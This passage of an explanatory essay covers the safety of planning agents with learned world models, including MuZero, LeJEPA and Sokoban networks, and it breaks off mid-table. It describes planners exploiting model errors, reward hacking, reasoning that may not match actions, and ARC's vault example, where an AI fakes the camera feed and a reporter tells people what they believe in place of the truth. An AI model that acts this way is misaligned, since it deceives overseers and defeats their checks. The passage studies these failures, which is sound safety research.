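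On Wall with DINO-WM, the check raised the success of the final plan from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Success also rose from 64% to 79% on Cube, and from 56% to 94% on Wall with JEPA-WM and the MPPI planner. In the two cases where Tian and colleagues timed it, the check lengthened planning by 0.2% and 3.1%, and the world model needed no retraining. A more familiar remedy, which penalises plans on which several separately trained models disagree, reached only 61% success on Wall.

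The check does less well elsewhere. On Reacher, where forces at the joints do not simply add up, success rose only from 37% to 41%. Success did not rise significantly in any of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and in some it fell, for example from 67% to 52% with JEPA-WM on PushT. Engineers therefore need to know whether a planner has a high adversarial rate before they apply the check. Testing for this means carrying out plans that may fail, which is easy in a simulator but not in a hospital ward.

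A longer search may weaken the check too. When the researchers doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check dropped from 76% to 65%. The planner may have started to find plans that exploit errors in both the model and the check, but the researchers did not test this.

In all of these plans, the agent was trying to reach the right place but missed, and nothing in the tasks could come to harm. The results fit Cannell's claim that an agent with prediction errors keeps aiming at the right thing, and they do not show that such errors give it a harmful goal. They still matter for safety because guardrails use the same predictions. In one example, DINO-WM predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. A guardrail meant to keep the agent out of the room on that side would have allowed the plan.

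### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

Engineers could try to fix such errors one at a time, as Tian and colleagues did with the position labels. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether an imperfect model can ever be free of exploitation. Exploitation usually means that a planner picks actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. The paper defines it formally in terms of how a model ranks policies.

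Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average if the world behaves as $T$ describes. Take $T$ to be the real world and $T'$ the agent's model of it. They are exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

A more accurate model can lead to a worse choice if it ranks the policies in the wrong order. Suppose a robot can carry a glass over carpet, which earns 8 points, or over a polished floor, which earns 5. If its model predicts 11 for the carpet and 8 for the floor, both predictions are wrong by 3 points, but the robot still picks the carpet. If the model instead predicts 7 and 7.5, the errors are only 1 and 2.5 points, but the robot picks the floor.

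The main theorem applies under these conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent can reach every state.
- The available policies include some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it very slightly. Mathematicians say that such a set contains an open set.
- In the real world and in the model, some of the available policies are better than others.
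- The model does not rank all the policies exactly as the real world does.

Unless a model ranks all policies in the order they would rank in the real world, it is exploitable, meaning that it puts at least one pair of policies in the wrong order.

The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the real reward but lowers the one the model predicts, then one small step in that direction and one in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the real and predicted rewards always rise and fall together, and the paper proves that the two rankings must then be identical.

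The result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, so limiting the agent to good policies does not avoid it. But the theorem only proves that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The two policies might differ by a tiny amount, or the planner might never choose between them. The theorem also does not directly cover a robot whose joints can take any angle, because such a robot has infinitely many states.

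To separate small errors from serious ones, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance $\tau$ (tau). It counts a reversal only if the real world prefers one policy by more than $\tau$ points and the model prefers the other by more than $\tau$. Let $\alpha$ again be the model's largest error in the probability of any event after one action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. No reversal of this size can occur as long as

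$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\tau)+\sqrt{(1-\tau)^2+4\tau/\alpha}}{2}$$

The left side is roughly the number of steps that count towards the score, so a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9 gives 10 steps. With a tolerance of 1 point and a model that is off by at most 1 percentage point, the limit is 11 steps. To raise it about tenfold, to 101 steps, engineers would need a model a hundred times as accurate, off by at most 0.01 percentage points.

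This guarantee is useful for short plans. But if the model rates two policies as almost equal, the agent may pick the one that is worse in reality by nearly 2 points, and the definition would not count this as a reversal. Finding $\alpha$ also requires comparing the model with the real probabilities for every state and action, as in certifying transitions.

### How model exploitation relates to reward hacking

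The definition follows Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on an imperfect reward by acting in ways that score badly on the true one. They kept the world fixed and compared two rewards. The rewards are hackable if some policy $\pi$ scores higher than another policy $\pi'$ on one reward and lower on the other.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. If a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, there is also a wrong reward that would reverse their ranking in the real world. Someone who saw only that the robot preferred the polished floor could not tell whether it had mispredicted the floor or had a reward that favoured it.

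A wrong reward can change an agent's behavior in ways that no error in its world model can. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and its reward depends only on which one it presses. Rewarding the wrong button would reverse its preference, but no error in its world model could, because its predictions do not affect the score.

The two problems also differ when an agent chooses from a short list of policies. For rewards, apart from a special case, there is always some imperfect reward that reverses no pair on the list. The paper shows that world models have no matching guarantee. For some lists, no world model can rank the policies differently from the real world without reversing a pair. The paper's counterexample uses three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same order, so exploitation cannot occur in that example.

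### When planning in a learned model is exact

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a more encouraging result about LeJEPA, the encoder training method that LeWorldModel builds on. LeJEPA uses pairs of related images, such as two nearby frames of a video. It trains the encoder to give both images in a pair similar latent states, while keeping all the latent states spread out in a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. Without this second requirement, the encoder could give every image the same latent state.

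Klindt and colleagues suppose that each image depends on a list of hidden variables $z$, such as the angles of a robot's joints. They prove that the encoder recovers these variables under the following conditions:

- The variables are independent of one another, and each follows a bell curve.
- Between the two images in a pair, they change according to $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ (eta) is random noise and $\rho$ (rho), a number between 0 and 1, measures how similar the images are.
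- The latent state contains as many numbers as there are hidden variables.
- Training reaches the best possible result.

The latent state is then $Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or a reflection, so the encoder does not bend or stretch the space of variables.

The method works because training favours the highest correlation between paired images, and an undistorted copy of a variable correlates more than a distorted one. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the undistorted copy has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic distortion has $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and a cubic one has $0.9^3 = 0.73$.

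Klindt and colleagues also prove that if the variables are independent, keep the same overall distribution and change by added noise, this guarantee holds only when they follow bell curves. They concede that no one can tell from observations alone whether the real world's hidden variables do. They prove separately that small departures from perfect training cause only small errors in the recovered variables.

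Their planning theorem says that if the latent state is $Qz$, the planner will find the same best plan as it would with the true variables. The cost $\ell$ must not change when someone rotates the state:

$$\ell(Rz, a) = \ell(z, a) \quad \text{for every rotation or reflection } R$$

The distance to a goal picture meets this condition because the encoder rotates the present state and the goal together, but a rule about a single variable usually doesn't. Suppose the hidden variables are a cup's tilt, which is 3, and its position, which is 0, and the encoder swaps them. A guardrail that treats the first number as the tilt would get 0 and approve a tipped cup.

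*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes this condition on costs as strong. Designers could avoid it by using labelled images to find which direction in the latent state corresponds to tilt. That should be fairly easy if the encoder has recovered the variables without distortion, but someone has to check this extra step.

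The planning theorem also assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions. Klindt and colleagues state that the theorem concerns only the encoder, and that the agent still has to learn what its actions do. Tian and colleagues' results are compatible with the theorem, because the error they found on Wall was that the model misjudged how far an action would move the agent.

### The robot-arm test

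Klindt and colleagues tested their theory on the simulated Reacher arm, whose two joint angles serve as the hidden variables. In one version, they drew the angles at random from bell curves, as the theory requires. In the other, they used angles from 10,000 recorded attempts by an agent that had already learned the task. They trained encoders on images of the arm and used $R^2$ to measure how closely the latent states matched the joint angles. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means the result is no better than guessing the average.

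$R^2$ reached 0.95 with random angles but never rose above 0.5 with the recorded attempts. The skilled agent kept returning to a narrow range of positions, often with the second joint near one of its limits, so the angles were far from normally distributed. In the best case, a simple linear fit still recovered each joint angle from the latent state with an $R^2$ of about 0.8.

To test planning, the researchers drew a straight line between the latent states of a starting image and a goal image. They looked up the real image closest to each point on the line and measured how directly the joints moved across these images. Over 30 pairs of start and goal, the paths from the encoder trained on random angles were about as direct as ideal ones, while the other encoder's paths were longer. This supports the claim that a faithful encoder helps with planning, but the arm never carried out a plan, and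 the test didn't involve predicting the effects of actions.

Reacher was also one of the tasks on which LeWorldModel did badly in Tian and colleagues' tests, failing 47% of the problems it had previously solved. Poor recovery of the joint angles might partly explain this, but the two groups used different encoders and nobody has tested the connection.

Klindt and colleagues suggest training encoders on something close to random exploration. This is easy with a simulated arm, but a household robot that explored at random would cause a lot of damage. Using recordings of careful behaviour instead would leave out many of the situations in which a safety check matters most.

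### A wrong prediction or a missing objective

Better predictions help only if the agent's objective covers the harm in question. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes an omitted objective from an underestimated cost. The robot that pushed a plate onto the floor to make room for a glass had an omitted objective. If it had a rule against spilling food but predicted that the plate would stay on the table, it would be underestimating a cost. The round-trip check cannot find an omitted objective. It would approve pushing the plate aside because the actions match their predicted results.

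A rule can also exist but take the wrong form. Wang and colleagues point out that a limit on average harm still permits rare disasters. Suppose designers allow an average of 2 points of damage per task. A plan with a 1% chance of causing 100 points of damage causes 1 point on average, so the robot may carry it out even if all its predictions are right.

The survey traces each failure to the first part of the system that went wrong. If the world model assigns high uncertainty to a plan and the planner ignores this, the planner is at fault. If the plan was sound but the arm moved too late, the fault is in execution. LeCun claims that failures are debuggable, but tracing an accident this way requires records of what the robot observed, what it predicted for each plan and what its motors did. Wang and colleagues note that studies of real systems often lack such records, so engineers cannot tell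 from a collision alone whether the world model was at fault.

Different kinds of evidence about a planning agent should not be treated as interchangeable. A model's confidence may match its accuracy on average but not on the plans a planner selects. Klindt and colleagues' $R^2$ scores measure what an encoder has learned, while Tian and colleagues measured what happened when an agent carried out its plans. Neither group tested an agent over months of use, with ageing sensors and repeated updates to its world model.

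## Do the imagined futures explain what the agent does?

Even when an imagined future matches reality at every step, an inspector may be unable to tell why the agent chose it. People can read an agent's goals from its plans only if the parts they can see determined the choice. Three arrangements common in working agents break this condition. The score may depend mainly on what the agent expects after the imagined future ends, the imagined states may leave out whatever the reward ignores, or the agent may act from a trained policy without consulting any imagined future.

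### After the last imagined step

With a value function's estimate of later reward added at the end of the imagined future, a plan's score becomes

$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{k}\,\hat{r}(z_k,a_k) + \gamma^{H} V(z_H)$$

where $V(z_H)$ is the estimate for the last imagined state. In the earlier example of two-step plans with a discount of 0.9, Plan B beat Plan A by 3.8 to 1.9. Now suppose the value function gives 5 to the state where A ends and 1 to the state where B ends:

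- Plan A: 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.95
- Plan B: 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 4.61

The agent picks A, the plan with less visible reward. Someone who watched both imagined futures and added up the rewards would have predicted B.

The agent may well be right. If B ends with a broken robot, the value function has corrected a serious flaw in the two-step score. But the 1 could also be a mistaken value for a good state, or the 5 a mistaken value for a bad one. The inspector sees the same two numbers in every case and can't tell from them what events they stand for.

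The end value can make up most of a score. If an agent earns the same reward at every step, the end value supplies a share of $\gamma^{H}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount and $H$ is the number of steps in the plan. For two steps at a discount of 0.9, that share is 81%. Longer plans reduce it, but discounts much closer to 1, which many designers choose, increase it. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) used a discount of 0.997 for video games and reported that a search of ordinary size in Pong looked about 15 steps ahead. With steady rewards, the end value would supply about 96% of such a plan's score. A program that plays Go usually receives its only reward when the game ends, so until the search reaches that point, every plan has a visible reward of zero and its score comes entirely from the value function.

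### Why the value function is not the reward

It is tempting to think of the value function as the reward with a longer view, so that anyone who has read the reward has in effect read both. The two are different kinds of object. A reward function takes one step and returns the points for that step. A value function takes a state and returns the average discounted total that the agent will collect from there if it follows a particular policy $\pi$:

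$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k} r_{k}\;\middle|\;s,\pi\right]$$

A state's value depends on the reward, how the world works and what the agent will do next. Suppose a robot earns a point for every second that a glass stays upright. When the glass starts to tip over the table's edge, the robot still earns its point for that second, but the state has a low value because the glass is about to fall. For another robot with quicker hands, the same state has a high value because that robot will catch the glass. The two robots have different value functions, both correct, even though their reward code is identical.

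Nobody can check a value function by comparing it directly with the reward, but engineers can check whether it is consistent, meaning that each state's value equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, if a step earns 1 point and leads to a state worth 5, the present state should be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. An estimate of 9 would show that something was wrong.

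This check works only for states that engineers have recorded. The usual training method has a similar limit, because it trains the value function partly on its own earlier estimates. In MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, the training target for video games is the reward from the next few real steps plus the search's estimate of all later reward. Real rewards therefore correct bad estimates mainly in states the agent visits often.

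### How MuZero plans without predicting the world

PlaNet at least trains a decoder that can turn its latent states into pictures. MuZero has no such part. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three trained functions:

- The representation function turns past observations into a latent state.
- The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state.
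- The prediction function takes a latent state and returns its value, along with a policy that gives each possible action a probability.

During training, MuZero imagines five steps along a sequence of actions it actually took. Training adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match the recorded rewards, the later results and the search's choices. Nothing requires a latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

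MuZero searches with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a branching tree of imagined futures one simulation at a time. At each branching point, the search follows the action $a$ with the highest

$$Q(z,a) + c\,p(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(z)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value the search has found so far after taking action $a$, $p$ is the policy network's probability for that action, and $c$ stays close to 1.25 in small searches. $N(z)$ counts the earlier simulations that chose an action at this point, and $N(z,a)$ counts those that chose $a$. After the simulations, MuZero picks its real move according to how often the search tried each move.

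The policy network therefore strongly influences which futures the agent imagines. After 16 simulations, an untried action with a probability of 10% gets a bonus of 1.25 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, while one with a probability of 1% gets only 0.05. The search may never try the second action, no matter how good its outcome would have been. An inspector who looks through the tree sees futures that the trained policy network has already filtered.

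In video games, an agent can often play well from its learned policy alone, without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well when it chose moves directly from its policy network. Adding search helped only slightly, and going beyond about 100 simulations brought no further improvement. They suggest that the policy network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. Search helped much more in Go.

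### Value equivalence

MuZero's success needs an explanation, since its model has no obligation to describe the world. The theory of value equivalence offers one. In 2021, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, in *Proper Value Equivalence*, defined a model as properly value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

$$\tilde{v}_{\pi}(s) = v_{\pi}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi \in \Pi$$

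where $v_{\pi}$ is the true value function of a policy and $\tilde{v}_{\pi}$ is the one the model implies. The model may be wrong about anything else.

Suppose a room contains a lamp that has no effect on the robot's reward. One model predicts that the lamp stays on, another that it stays off, and a third that it flickers. If their other predictions are identical, all three assign the same value to any given policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that such irrelevant features allow many different models to give every policy the right value. They also prove that any such model is good enough for planning, because the best policy according to the model is also the best in the real world. This holds even if the model gives the right value only to policies that never choose at random.

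This helps performance but makes inspection harder. The robot in the earlier example pushed someone's dinner onto the floor because its reward gave the plate no weight. A value-equivalent model doesn't need to predict what happens to the plate. It could have the plate vanish at the first touch and still get every value right. The imagined future would then omit the harm for the same reason the reward does, and an inspector who watched it for signs of a bad reward would find none.

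A perfectly value-equivalent model would also rank every policy as the real world does, so it would avoid the exploitation that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes. Its imagined futures could still misdescribe the room. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such models as correct about value even when they are wrong about the full range of observations.

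The guarantee applies to exact value equivalence over all the relevant policies, which training does not produce. Grimm and colleagues connect a simplified version of MuZero's training objective to value equivalence only for the policy that collected the data, but a planner is useful because it considers ways of acting that differ from that policy.

### What researchers found in MuZero's latent states

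de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the latent states directly. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to get up a hill, with latent states of only four numbers. The agent had learned a recognisable map of the car's positions and speeds, although it had trained only on signals derived from reward. The map was stretched so that states with similar values lay close together.

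They then traced one successful run in two ways. They encoded each real observation, and separately they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics function to generate the later latent states from the same actions. The two paths should coincide, but the imagined one ran through a completely different region of the latent space, and the researchers saw this repeatedly. So someone who had learned to interpret the agent's latent states from real observations could not assume that the same interpretation would work for imagined ones. de Vries and colleagues proposed adding a training penalty for the gap between the paths and a decoder trained to recover the real observation from an imagined state.

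Two years later, in *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model was value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 agents on the video game Breakout. The model predicted the rewards of its own policy almost perfectly over short stretches, but the errors grew with every added step and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. On the control tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later, so a search through an early model could easily have missed those policies.

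The researchers then removed the policy network's influence and let the search treat all actions alike. To isolate the world model, they also replaced the value function with random play inside the model. This search had some success with the pole but failed completely at landing the spacecraft and at Breakout. With the policy network back in place, search improved on the policy network alone in both control tasks, but not in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the policy network keeps the search where the model is accurate. This protects the agent from its model's mistakes, but it also means that the imagined futures cannot explain a choice by themselves, because part of the explanation is why the agent imagined those futures and not others.

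Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with such a decoder on small-board Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The decoder did not noticeably affect overall play. The decoded pictures of board games stayed clear for a few imagined steps and then blurred, and those of Atari games were worse. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the decoder could not recover the ball even from a real observation, yet the agent played well. The agent must have been tracking the ball in some form, so the failure may lie in the decoder, but a person watching the decoded game would still not have seen the ball.

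In Gomoku, MuZero's search trees included positions that cannot occur in a real game. Some branches placed a stone on an occupied square, and others continued after a player had won. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already done so, and the predicted value correctly continued to favour Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end of the game.

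Guei and colleagues attribute the good play to averaging. The search uses the mean value over a whole branch, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. Averaging has limits, since scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search grew to thousands of simulations. Averaging also makes individual futures less informative, because the move depends on many imagined positions, some of them impossible. An inspector shown only the most-visited future would get a simpler explanation of the decision than the search supports.

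MuZero's opacity comes from its training objective, and other planners have different objectives. The LeWorldModel agent and its relatives learn to predict the latent states of future images whether or not a reward depends on them, so they are less likely to leave the plate out of their latent states. But predicting well and deciding well require different information, and *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that no single test can evaluate a latent state for both.

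### Policies trained in imagination

The Dreamer agents, developed by Hafner and colleagues, practise in a world model and then act from a trained policy, without search. During practice, a policy network proposes actions, the world model predicts what follows, and training adjusts the policy to improve the imagined results. As He and colleagues note, Dreamer uses imagined experience only to train the policy.

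Editing the reward shows how a Dreamer-style robot differs from a planner. Suppose the owner of the dinner-table robot adds a large penalty for touching plates. A planner that reads the reward from its code will apply the penalty to the next plan it scores. A Dreamer-style robot will keep pushing plates until it has practised under the new reward, because it learned its habits under the old one. Until then, its objective differs from the stated reward, even though both versions of the rule were written correctly.

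The imagined futures from training still help to explain how the policy came about. If practice in imagination improves real behaviour, the latent states must have captured something that matters for the task, although *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* warns that this does not make them transparent. But the training futures do not establish what the finished policy will do, since it may have learned a shortcut, like the arm that always goes to the window seat. An inspector can run the policy inside the world model, but the resulting future is a forecast of the agent's behaviour and plays no part in causing it. Researchers can measure whether that matters in practice.

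### Predicting an agent's next five moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared the two kinds of evidence. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one careless move can make a level impossible. They trained four agents:

- MuZero plans with a world model and a hand-written search.
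- Thinker also plans with a world model, but it learns for itself how to search.
- DRC has no world model or search procedure. It does better when it gets more time to compute, which suggests that it plans internally.
- IMPALA has no world model either and shows no sign of planning.

For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast the agent's next five actions from its current state and action. One version of the predictor also received information from inside the agent. For MuZero, this was the imagined future that the search had visited most. For Thinker, it was all of the imagined futures. For the other two agents, it was the activations, which are the numbers a neural network produces as it computes. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

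The predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time when given only the state and action, and 87% of the time when also given the plan. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount, while the activations of DRC and IMPALA brought only a moderate improvement. This is the best direct evidence that a planning agent's imagined futures help predict its behaviour. The result was not guaranteed, because MuZero searches again at every move and may abandon the plan that the predictor saw.

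The other kind of evidence came from simulation. The researchers trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA and ran each agent inside it for five steps. The agents did not use this model themselves. The predictor did even better with these simulations than with the plans of MuZero and Thinker. So people can predict what an agent will do even if it does not plan openly, as long as they have an accurate simulator to run it in.

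Accurate simulators are rare outside games, so Chung and colleagues made the world models worse in three ways. They shrank the model, cancelled a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or displayed the player up to one square from its true position. The shrunken model let boxes pass through walls. In all three settings, plans generally lost less of their power to predict the agent's actions than simulations did. They suggest that a planner can choose sensibly as long as its values and rewards are roughly right, whereas an agent inside a bad simulation meets situations unlike those it trained on and behaves oddly.

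They also painted a random empty square blue, which made no difference to the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. The plans of MuZero and Thinker helped considerably when the world model was accurate. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because those agents gained nothing by tracking a square that never affected their reward. With the worsened models, neither plans nor simulations were consistently better. For safety, predicting events matters more than predicting actions, because an owner cares whether the plate ends up on the floor and only indirectly about the sequence of arm movements.

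The 87% also depends on a design choice. Chung and colleagues gave MuZero the world model from Thinker, which predicts readable game states, and added a training penalty so that it would keep track of everything on the board, including the blue square. The original MuZero has neither feature. Their result supports building planners with readable models, but it does not show that people could read MuZero as DeepMind built it. The penalty did not hurt play, but predicting everything in view is much harder in a kitchen than on a small grid.

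Finally, predicting five moves is a weak test of whether people know an agent's goal. The predictor had learned from up to 50,000 recorded moves by the same agent on ordinary levels, so it could have learned where the agent tends to go without learning why. Nobody changed a plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would change too.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did make such changes, to a DRC agent that had trained on 250 million moves. They first guessed that the agent's network might represent, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right or never.

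They tested the guess with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from a network's activations. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. The probes did far better when given the agent's activations than when given the board, so the agent had evidently computed the answers already.

Together, the answers for the whole board form a map of arrows leading from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these maps develop as the agent computed. In one level, the agent began with an obvious route, found that it would not work and built a longer one. It extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and worked on several at once. The researchers could also make the agent carry out a different plan by altering its activations to insert that plan. This is stronger evidence than a successful forecast, because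 it shows that the plan affects the behaviour.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Groups of activations, called path channels, each represent one direction of pushing. A high number at a square means that a box on that square will go in that direction. The connections between the channels encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a world model that nobody designed. These connections extend a path one square at a time from the box and from the goal. When a path hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another route take over.

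DRC's activations had helped Chung and colleagues' predictor only moderately, but the two results do not necessarily conflict. Their agent had trained for a tenth as long as the one Bush and colleagues studied, and their predictor had to find the useful patterns unaided, while Bush and colleagues knew which concepts to look for. Those concepts were easy to guess in Sokoban, because each square of the board has its own place in the network and a plan can be described as a set of arrows. A probe finds only the concepts that researchers think to test for, and the concepts in a household robot's plans would be harder to guess.

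These experiments support the hope that people can read plans inside trained networks. They also suggest that a planning agent may plan outside the part its engineers labelled the planner. If training can produce a search inside DRC, it might also produce one inside MuZero's policy network or the critic in LeCun's design. That search could judge outcomes by standards that are not in the official score. None of these researchers looked for one there. Until someone does, an inspector who has read every imagined future in the official planner cannot be sure of having read all the agent's plans.

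### Written reasoning in language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually have no separate world model to inspect, and the nearest equivalent to an imagined future is the reasoning they write out before they act. This reasoning is much easier to read than a list of numbers, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the action. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, measured a related problem by having language models explain the choices of three trained players of the open-world game Crafter. They scored each explanation by testing the predictions it implied. If an explanation claimed that the player made a stone pickaxe in order to get iron, a tester could remove the iron from the scene and see whether the player still made the pickaxe. Explanations that a language model wrote without checks rated 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only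 14% of the predictions drawn from them came true. When the system had to test its claims against the player before answering, the figure rose to 46%. These results do not measure how faithfully a language model reports its own reasons, which it might do better or worse than it explains another system's choices. But the same test would work on an agent's written reasoning. A tester could change a fact that the reasoning cites and see whether the action changes.

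## Does the reward refer to the right thing in the world?

A planning agent that predicts correctly and always picks the plan with the most stated reward can still go wrong if the reward is about the wrong thing. The robot that pushed a dinner plate onto the floor had a reward that left the plate out. Even a reward that leaves nothing out can go wrong, because a program has to compute it from something it can read, such as an image or a number that a person typed. If the designers want a clean floor or a safe diamond, the agent may instead pursue readings that give high reward, whatever happens to the floor or the diamond.

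Cannell's diamond-tool agent avoids this problem because Minecraft's record of a player's tools cannot differ from the tools the player has. Outside games, designers often rely on human judgement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a common method. People choose between pairs of recorded trajectories, engineers fit a neural network to predict their choices, and the network supplies the reward. People can base those choices only on what the recordings show.

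### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI safe. The SmartVault protects a diamond with a vast array of sensors and moving parts, which are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI runs them:

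1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and engineers train a network to predict those judgements.
3. A planner searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the best judgement.

The predictor is the agent's world model, and the network that imitates human judgement supplies its stated reward.

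One plan stops a thief. Another lets the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake. If both plans end with the same picture, they get the same score. Let $c(w)$ be the video that the camera records when the world is in condition $w$, and let $R$ be the judgement of that video. Then for any two conditions $w$ and $w'$,

$$c(w)=c(w') \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(c(w))=R(c(w'))$$

However carefully people judge the videos, they cannot give different scores to identical ones.

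Faking the video can even score higher than protecting the diamond. Suppose a video scores 100 points if it shows the diamond in place and zero otherwise. The best real defence succeeds 95% of the time, so it scores 95 points on average. Taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens works 99.9% of the time, so it averages 99.9 points. An agent with perfect predictions will tape up the photograph. This is not a prediction error, because the camera will show a diamond.

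### Why more cameras do not settle it

The owner could install more cameras, including some that watch the other cameras. Fewer states of the world would then produce the same footage, so deception would be harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all, and nobody can know in advance how many are enough. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

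One response to their report proposed leaving a sensor out of the scoring and using it to detect failures. A planner scored only on one camera gains nothing by fooling a second, hidden one, so a disagreement between the two could reveal that the first had been fooled. But if people reject every plan that fails the hidden check and search again, they start selecting for plans that pass it, including any that fool both sensors.

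The person who receives extra data must also be able to interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that sends its operator its camera feed and its laser distance measurements. The operator has all the data the drone has but cannot interpret the laser points, so the drone may know much more about the shapes around it than the operator does.

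### Asking the predictor what it knows

To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor must in some sense represent the theft and the fake. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an added component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the camera would be fooled. They call the problem of training a reporter to answer honestly "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

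The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. The trouble is that two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

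The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened. When the planner finds a trick that no person would notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond was stolen, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people labelling the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

Better labels help only up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then label the result truthfully. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws, and the observer checks only three of them while the operator exploits another. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong. A reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, gets it right but would still be fooled by a trick that relies on physics no person understands.

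AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor. Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, that model would contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond or a robber, and people could use it to label only the video itself. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, and finding how people's concepts correspond to the model's became ARC's main concern.

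### Penalties that might favour an honest reporter

Since both reporters can give the same answers throughout training, Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how the reporters compute those answers. If human simulators have some internal feature that direct translators lack, training could penalise it. For each penalty, the researchers tried to imagine a case in which it would fail. The last row of the table comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports ideas that outsiders submitted to a competition.

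| Training would discourage | Why this might favour honesty | How a dishonest reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor could be more complex still |
| Long computation | A simulator has to reason as a person would for every answer | Imitating a person may take less time than searching a huge predictor |
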